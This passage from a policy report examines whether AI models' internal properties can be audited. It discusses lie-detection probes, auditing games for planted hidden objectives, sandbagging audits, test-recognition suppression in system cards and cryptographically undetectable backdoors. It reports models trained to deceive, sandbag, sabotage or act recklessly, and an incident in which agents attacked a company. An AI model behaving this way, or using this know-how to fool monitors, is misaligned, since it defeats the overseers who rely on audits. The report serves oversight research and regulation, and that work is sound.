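| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

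The first two detectors use activations and the other two use outputs. The model that reads the written reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. The Apollo-style probe also failed when they instructed, rather than trained, a model to hide the user's gender, so it seems not to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed version, at 0.85, so the training probably caused its drop on the trained models.

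Encouragingly, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of 31 open models told to lie. Nobody knows whether this also holds for lies that a model learned in training. None of the 13 models had been trained to evade the detectors.

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", which they think is far out of reach with current methods. A ban on hidden objectives would need support for something like this stronger kind of claim.

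Asking a model about its internal properties is no substitute for measuring them. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes/no questions to the standard release of Llama 3.3 70B, it falsely confessed on four, including "Do you have a hidden objective?" The Qwen models falsely confessed much less often in a similar test, so this may be a weakness of one older model. Which internal states a model can put into words is itself a research question, which Gurnee and others studied in July 2026 in work on verbalizable representations.

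### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games are closer to what a regulator's inspector would do. One team plants an objective in a model, and other teams try to discover it.

Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025 (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The researchers trained a model to exploit quirks in the program that scores answers during training, for example by adding a film recommendation where nobody wanted one, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, according to a United Nations University summary of the study.

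This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for reading internals, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which may describe the objective in plain language. An inspector who received only the weights might do worse. The game also involved only one model, which was flawed, so it did not test whether the teams would correctly clear a sound model.

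Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it not to confess, it resisted every method they tried that used only its outputs. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into "features", each ideally corresponding to one concept. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different quirks and on the training documents that described them. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and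 are unsure whether this feature would have helped a team that didn't.

AuditBench, the collection of 56 flawed models described earlier, allows a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the flawed model's internals, by having a helper model write many opening passages for the flawed model to continue.

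Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered the agent's success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. Some individual results were much better. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

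The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same instruments. But an inspector who has to give a single verdict cannot submit ten guesses, and AuditBench has no sound models, so it cannot measure false alarms on them.

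Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound ones. A researcher correctly classified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations per model produced by an automated agent. The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging obscured a few damning conversations. The successful audit relied on the models' behaviour rather than their internal properties, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

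### Concealed skills and hazardous knowledge

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and scored poorly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

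The auditors had 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three sound models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also responded to the distracting habits. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

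The auditors did restore the concealed skill in every sandbagging model by training each one on a single correct answer to a question from the same test. This training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding anything. A limit on hazardous knowledge would not require that proof, because the inspector only has to establish whether the model has the knowledge, not why it did not show it.

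Training on a different kind of task did not reveal the skill, so inspectors would need correct answers to the actual dangerous questions. Skills hidden behind a password may also be easier to recover than skills a model conceals without having been deliberately trained to.

Researchers have also made progress in showing that a model lacks certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted learning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

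This measurement is close to what a requirement on hazardous knowledge would need, because it compares how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge. The inspector needs the weights but does not have to interpret them. However, the models were much smaller than frontier models.

### Recognising a test

Anthropic examines this property in its system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on reading and suppressing the model's internal representation of being evaluated. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with activation oracles, autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output.

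According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and reran its automated audits. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse, while most other results changed little.

This experiment is the closest existing counterpart to the illustrative clause on test-dependent safety. Taken at face value, its results show that the model behaved somewhat better when it could recognise a test. But the commentary offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, since tests and misuse attempts both often involve contrived requests. Suppressing the suspicion would then also make the model worse at refusing real criminals. An inspector would have to distinguish between these explanations, for example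 by measuring whether the intervention also makes the model worse at spotting misuse that looks nothing like a test.

The suppression was also incomplete, because it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on unstated awareness. A method that suppresses only part of a representation could understate how much the model's behaviour depends on it, so a faulty model might pass.

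Later cards extend the approach. Anthropic tracked features associated with deception and test recognition across samples of Claude Mythos Preview's work during training, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party digest of the model's card. An unofficial copy of the June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals suggest it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An inspector could not easily have found evidence of such awareness in the actions alone.

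Measurements of test recognition do not always agree, even when they use only outputs. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models in one measurement and less often in another. Anthropic believes the second result is wrong, but a regulator would need a validated method to know which to trust. Anthropic also runs these experiments on its own models, and the published findings do not establish an error rate.

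### Written reasoning on newer models

The best lie detector in Cooney and colleagues' comparison uses the model's written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which also worsens the prospects for lie detection.

The detector that reads the transcript scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not write out its reasoning at length before answering. It scored above 0.9 on most of the newer reasoning models. A design that moved more of the reasoning out of the text could push the score back down. Probes might then become more important, because they read the model's activations, which would still be available, but they did badly on trained lies.

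### Listing every mechanism

All these methods look for a particular fault, so a clean result may only mean that the method missed it. Enumerative safety is the hope of avoiding this problem by listing every mechanism in a model and showing that none is dangerous. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that going through all of a model's features was a promising way to support claims about everything the model could do, such as the claim that it will never deliberately deceive anyone.

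Inspectors cannot simply go through the neurons one by one, because a single neuron usually takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. A network with n neurons in a layer has only n perpendicular directions in which to store concepts, but it can fit in far more if they are merely close to perpendicular. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it by writing the activations h as

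h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and e is whatever the features fail to explain. For any given input, most of the f values are zero.

Enumerative safety would require e to be too small to hide anything dangerous, but e is still large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations they studied. The list was also incomplete, since the model could name all the London boroughs but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A mechanism that responds to one secret phrase would be harder to find than a borough, because the phrase might never appear in the text used to build the list.

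People would also have to label the features correctly. In the replicated auditing game, the feature that tracked the planted objective responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama. Someone reviewing millions of features would have had little reason to examine it more closely.

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would not be enough, because harmless features can combine harmfully. For example, knowledge of computer security and an ability to tell when nobody is watching are each unremarkable in a capable model, but they could be harmful together. With 34 million features, there are nearly 600 trillion possible pairs, as well as larger combinations. Inspectors would therefore also need to know how features influence one another and which combinations can occur. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that many studies of mechanisms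 in language models examine how a model predicts a single fragment of text, whereas real use involves long outputs.

A narrower version may be more realistic. If researchers could show that every harmful plan must pass through a small set of mechanisms, inspectors could examine only those. This would require evidence that no other route exists, which nobody has for a large model.

### What mathematics rules out

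Mathematical proof avoids relying on samples, and it works for small networks. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and once those settings are fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. A verification program can therefore search the possible settings for a violation of a stated rule, and if there is none, it has proved that the rule always holds.

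A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues (2017) found ways to rule out most of them without checking each one, and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit for such proofs at a few thousand neurons.

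NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so some large networks may be much easier to verify than others, and developers might be able to design them that way. A regulator could instead accept a statistical estimate in place of a proof. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that one such method came within 1% of the exact answers on the aircraft networks in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. The statistical method assumes that disturbances are random, so it does not cover somebody searching for the one input that causes harm.

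Even a fast verification program would need a precise statement to prove. Engineers can express "treat a distant, much slower aircraft as no threat" as inequalities on inputs and outputs, but nobody yet knows how to express "has no hidden objective" that way.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a different kind of limit. Its results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

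One kind of backdoor works on almost any model. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in tiny details of the input and changes the output if it finds one. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the attacker's secret key, so no practical amount of testing will find an input that triggers the backdoor. An inspector with access to the weights might still notice the mechanism.

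The other backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple learning method that first multiplies the data by random numbers and then trains only the last step. The attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution that no efficient test can tell apart from the normal one, and then knows how to flip the finished model's answer by making small changes to an input.

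If the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network. A certificate that covers deliberate sabotage by the developer therefore cannot be based on the finished weights alone. But one construction requires the attacker to choose the hidden key, and the other requires the attacker to choose the random numbers. An auditor who supervised where those numbers came from could block the second construction. The proof of white-box undetectability covers only simple networks, not large language models. There is no reason to expect an objective that arises by accident to be hidden by cryptography, so it may be much easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2024 that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected, though only for certain kinds of model.

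### Will interpretability become reliable?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability research and co-wrote the deception detector study with Smith and Chughtai, argued in May 2025 that *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He sees the appeal of examining a model's internals, since a deceptive model could tell its evaluators whatever they want to hear, but its internal computations should be harder to fake. But he thinks that current tools leave too much unexplained, that researchers often cannot tell whether an explanation is right, and that failing to find deception is weak evidence that none exists. More capable models might also represent things in ways that today's tools do not capture.

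Nanda still recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, where even an imperfect method can catch some of what the others miss. He doubts that behavioural tests will become highly reliable either.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI and hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives a different reason to persist, arguing that alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, so nobody can fully establish it without looking inside the model. This may be true, but the need for interpretability doesn't show that it can establish alignment.

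Optimists can point out that developers now use these tools in audits of their most capable models, and that researchers can test an explanation by changing the activations and observing the effect. Cooney and colleagues also found that detectors work better on more capable models. This is evidence against the worry that progress in AI will make internals harder to read, at least for models told to lie.

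Results since Nanda wrote mostly support him on reliability. Probes performed close to chance at detecting lies that models had been trained to tell. In the sandbagging game, auditors with probes accused every sound model, and on the hardest AuditBench models, tools that read internals made an AI investigator less successful. These tests do not settle what is possible, because most used a few open models and methods that researchers are still improving. The strongest evidence that reliability had improved would be a blind trial in which auditors correctly classified many models from different developers, including sound ones and ones trained to defeat the detectors.

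Even Nanda's position leaves room for using internal measurements in regulation, for example as one part of the evidence in a safety case.

### The six candidates compared

| Property | Best evidence | Main gap | Fit for a pass/fail rule now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specified hazardous knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues' small models resisted extensive retraining | Not shown for frontier models, which may infer missing facts or read them in a prompt | Nearly, for a fixed list and a fixed amount of retraining |
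| No hidden trigger or concealed objective | Three of four teams found a planted objective in Anthropic's game, with weights and training data | Methods often fail on models trained to conceal, and a clean result does not show absence | No |
| Assertions match what the model represents as true | Probes reached 0.81–0.85 balanced accuracy on models told to lie | They fell to 0.52–0.65 on models trained to lie | No |
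| Same behaviour whether or not it recognises a test | Suppressing test recognition changed some of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour | Suppression is incomplete and may impair other judgments; no known error rate | Not yet, but suitable for trials and disclosure |
| Written reasoning reveals intentions | A model reading the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained liars | The researchers selected readable lies, and GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor | No, but useful as supporting evidence |
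| No forbidden training practice | Auditors can inspect records and rerun parts of the training | Records may be false or incomplete | Possibly, because it does not depend on interpretability |

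## Who would do the checking, and with what access?

Even with a validated test, a regulator would need a laboratory to run it, access to the model's weights, and the power to act on the result. A hypothetical inspection under the illustrative clause on test-dependent safety shows how these might work together.

### One model, from application to update

The clause starts to apply when a developer wants to connect a trained model to tools. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and sends it to the regulator. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one number in the file, so it identifies the model without revealing anything useful about it.

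The weights stay in the developer's data centre. The regulator assigns an accredited laboratory, whose staff bring their own inputs and copy of Method T. They load the weights onto machines with no outside connection and recompute the hash to confirm that they have the right file. They run each input twice, as the clause requires, and leave with the counts of harmful actions. The developer's engineers may check that no part of the weights leaves the building, but they do not see the inputs.

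The laboratory sends the same report to the developer and the regulator on the same day. The developer gets a fixed time to point out factual errors, and the public gets a summary. The regulator then issues or refuses the certificate. The laboratory only reports a number, so it avoids some of the pressure of deciding whether a very valuable product goes on sale.

A refusal also needs to be enforced. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for commercial buyers as well as sellers of unregistered models. Suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch", perhaps with customers' software checking the register each time it calls the model. The proposed register would require only disclosure, but a regulator could also require a certificate. The register would be less useful against models that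 developers run only for themselves, which the clause also covers.

A month later, the developer fine-tunes the model to fix a fault in its coding. The hash changes, so the certificate no longer applies, and customers stay on the old version until the new one passes. If the developer updates monthly and each inspection wrongly fails 1% of sound models, the developer has an 11% chance of at least one false failure in a year, even if every version is sound (1 − 0.99¹²). Developers would probably respond by releasing fewer, larger updates.

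The hash would not reveal a new tool or a change to the standing instructions, because neither alters the weights. It also would not prove that customers are getting the inspected file. A company might serve a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely, which is cheaper to run and may behave slightly differently. To check, inspectors could put the same questions to the public service and the inspected copy many times and compare the patterns of answers.

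### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the inspector gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Responses to prompts, sometimes with written reasoning and the raw scores for each next piece of text | Behavioural tests, and checks on whether a monitor can follow the reasoning |
| Activations (part of grey-box access) | Internal readings for chosen inputs, and perhaps permission to change them | Probes for insincere assertions, and suppressing the representation of being tested |
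| Full weights (white-box) | The whole model, with permission to retrain a copy | Searches for hidden triggers, and measuring how much effort it takes to restore hazardous knowledge |
| Training records | Data, code and logs of what the developer rewarded | Checks for forbidden training practices |

Access to training records is separate from access to weights, since an inspector could have all the weights and still not know how the developer produced them. The teams that found the planted objective in Anthropic's auditing game had both weights and training data, so a regulator that wanted similar results should ask for both.

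Developers have good reasons to worry about giving inspectors this access. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model and can usually remove its safeguards. The simplest protection is to have inspectors work on the developer's premises and equipment, with limits on what they can copy. Alternatively, the developer could run the model and send inspectors the activations they request. This is convenient, but inspectors would have to trust the developer not to send activations from a different model.

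A secure enclave deals with part of this problem. It is a protected area of a chip that decrypts programs and data only inside itself and produces a signed record of which program ran on which file. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the laboratory supplies an encrypted test, and only the agreed result comes out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using PySyft software and Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

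Enclaves suit a fixed procedure like Method T better than an open-ended search. Someone searching for an unknown objective tries one idea after another, checking the activations each time, and each check leaks a little more information. For that kind of work, a locked room at the developer's offices is probably better for now.

### The four levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

The paper has contributors from over two dozen organisations, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Its proposal is for private auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, and it grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

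| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; answers from several versions of a model, plus some documents | Obvious dangerous capabilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
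| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and training data | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates, and they set their dates assuming that significant investment would begin soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

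Level 2 auditors would use some access to internals to look for sandbagging, but auditors would get full white-box access and do thorough interpretability work only at level 3. A serious search for hidden objectives is therefore beyond what the paper recommends for the near term. The levels also combine depth of access with breadth of coverage. A conformity assessment for one property might need access to the weights for a week but no staff interviews, so it would require deeper access than level 2 while covering far less than level 1.

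Narrow inspections can lead to what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses the thing examined but misjudges the company's risk. A developer keeps many models, including research versions with wider permissions than anything it sells. An accurate certificate for the best-behaved model could still mislead people. Likewise, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when other software splits the job into innocent-looking steps.

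A regulator would therefore need a reliable list of each developer's models before it chose which to inspect. Auditors could help by comparing the computing power a company's chips could have supplied with the amount its declared projects used, much as checking PIP's gel purchases could have exposed its fraud. This is still hard to do for AI, and at the lower levels auditors would mostly have to take the company's figures on trust.

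### Who has the power to look?

The European Commission has the strongest legal power of the bodies considered here. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to assess compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets software send questions to a model and receive its answers.

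The Article does not mention weights or activations, but a company would struggle to argue that "further appropriate technical means" excludes them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93, and where necessary ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. So the AI Office could look for a hidden objective today if it had a good enough method. However, it investigates when it has grounds to, and a company does not need its approval before releasing a model.

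Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may insist on review at its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on its risk framework and disclosures, and must assess the developer's internal controls.

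The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting processes to showing that they operate as intended. That is mainly a check on process, but the audit could still extend to a model's internals in two ways. If the developer promised in its framework to test for hidden objectives, the auditor would have to check whether it did. The same section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publicly claimed its model had no hidden objective might have to show the auditor its evidence. A cautious developer could avoid both kinds of scrutiny by promising less in its framework and claiming less in public.

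The auditor cannot block a release. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the Illinois General Assembly also gave state officials access only to a redacted version. The attorney general enforces the Act, and penalties rise from $1 million to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

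California has started by setting standards for auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the metrics and methods they propose to use, which could include measurements of a model's internals. But the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require developers to hire such an organization. An audit would be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. According to CIO Dive, the companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency.

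An early version of SB 813 came much closer to conformity assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows in its bill history that private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Because there is no agreed test for a model's safety, the presumption could have protected developers whose certificates were very weak evidence that their models were safe.

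In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could inspect a model during training, when a flaw may be easier to fix. Evaluators could measure internal properties only if the company gave them the necessary access, which it could later withdraw.

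On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the accord's elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, so the audit would address a model's hidden objective only if those procedures included searching for one.

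| Body | Could it check an internal property? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, given a suitable method and access | It can seek restriction or withdrawal, but release needs no approval |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Only if the developer has promised or claimed something about one | No |
| California verification organisation | If a developer hires it to do so | No |
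| Embedded evaluators | If the company's terms allow it | Only if the company agrees |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably only as part of checking internal controls | No legal power |

More rules may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Who pays the auditor?

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. California has a similar rule for its designated organisations, which may charge market rates to the companies they assess.

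These rules prevent the crudest bribes. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. At level 3, they want someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

They also mention a common rule in other fields that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only on frontier AI would need at least ten clients of equal size to meet the 10% limit. If only about 5 to 15 companies fall under the EU's rules, that auditor would have to audit most of the industry, so the limit would be hard to apply unless auditors could also earn money elsewhere.

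An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their behaviour. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the free credits made METR lenient. But an evaluator that needs a company's money, models and permission to do its job has three reasons to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator that uses a related model might also miss faults that the models share.

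Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own independence, covering access, payment that depends on results, and when to step aside. Such standards help, but there is good evidence for going further. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

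The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. All of these changes would be feasible for AI. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee, choose the testing laboratory, and send a second laboratory to repeat some of the measurements. Rechecking a model would also be easier than rechecking a chimney, because the model's weights are the same on the second visit.

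### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators often lack the staff to check everything, so they delegate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under this system, but two 737 MAX crashes exposed serious weaknesses in it.

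The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software that later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes activated without warning. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey of the employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

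The FAA also missed a change to the software. Boeing's original design let the software move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and the company later raised this limit to about 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase. The same could happen when a developer updates an AI model a month after inspection, which is a strong reason to make a certificate lapse automatically.

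In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. It also restricted delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. An AI regulator could adopt a similar restriction by delegating routine measurements and keeping a few decisions for itself, such as whether researchers' validation of a measurement method covers a new kind of model.

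Embedded evaluators would be better placed than Boeing's representatives if an outside organisation employed them. But they would still work among the people they assess and depend on the company for access, so they should be able to contact the regulator directly and have the right to report a serious finding without asking the company first.

### Laboratories, reference models and comparisons

Even an honest auditor can get the measurement wrong. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) say that a basic obstacle to auditing AI is the lack of uniform criteria that auditors can readily apply. Other industries deal with this partly through accreditation, in which an outside body checks whether a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. The usual standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and how it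 estimates the uncertainty in its results. A laboratory accredited to use a probe on one family of models should need separate accreditation to search for hidden triggers in another.

Somebody also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can bar them from doing so. An AI equivalent could reopen old inspections, remeasure the models and withdraw accreditation from careless laboratories.

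Laboratories would need a shared collection of reference models with known flaws to validate their methods. A national measurement institute, such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, could keep it. The most useful reference models would be altered copies of current frontier models, which contain the developers' most valuable property. The regulator's staff might therefore have to make the alterations inside each developer's data centre and leave the copies there under seal. Older open models would be much easier to share, but success on them is weaker evidence about the newest systems.

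The collection would also let several laboratories measure the same model without knowing the right answer. Statisticians divide the variation in their results into two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the spread when one laboratory repeats its own measurement, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total spread for a laboratory picked at random. Suppose a rule allows a model to represent at most 2.5% of its assertions as false. If s_r is 0.1 percentage points and s_L is 0.3, then s_R is about 0.32.

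A model whose average across all laboratories is 2.8% should fail. If results are normally distributed, it would still pass at about 17% of laboratories. A developer free to try five laboratories would have a 61% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.83⁵). Repeating the test at one laboratory would barely help, because that laboratory's bias would stay the same. The regulator should assign the laboratory and find out why laboratories differ. Mahale's experiment suggests that unspecified settings would explain a large part of the difference.

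Comparisons can also identify a single poor laboratory. The organiser gives each one a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers tolerable. A laboratory that reported 3.1% for a reference model with an accepted value of 2.0% and a σ of 0.3 would score 3.7. By convention, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and the laboratory has to find the cause. For AI, the organiser should mix these specimens with real inspections where it can, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested may take more care than usual.

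## Should internal-property requirements replace risk management?

A certificate would cover one property of one model, and the developer would still have to manage every other risk. Internal-property requirements therefore could not fully replace risk management, however good the instruments became. They might replace part of it, and the main objections concern how large that part should be and how soon the change should start.

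### Does AI vary too much for fixed rules?

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to roadside barriers, which help only if somebody knows where the road goes. AI models differ in their design, training, use and the problems they cause, and one database lists more than 1,000 risks. Coglianese and Crum would rather require companies to keep AI on a "leash", which is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's scheme.

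They cite evidence that such rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and food-borne illness fell after hazard-planning rules for food took effect. But they warn that without continuing oversight, companies may write the required plans only as a formality.

Being able to measure a model's internal properties would answer part of their argument. One of their examples is a ban on giving a model any data about race, which could fail because the model may learn to discriminate from zip codes instead. An inspector who could see whether the model infers an applicant's race, and whether that inference changes its decision, could enforce a rule against the discrimination itself. That rule, like a ban on hidden objectives, would apply to models of many designs.

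Even with requirements on a model's internal properties, its uses would still create a variety of problems. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and later lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. The model's internals haven't changed, but a mistake could now kill a customer. A regulator could write a rule about allergy advice, but someone would first have to think of the danger.

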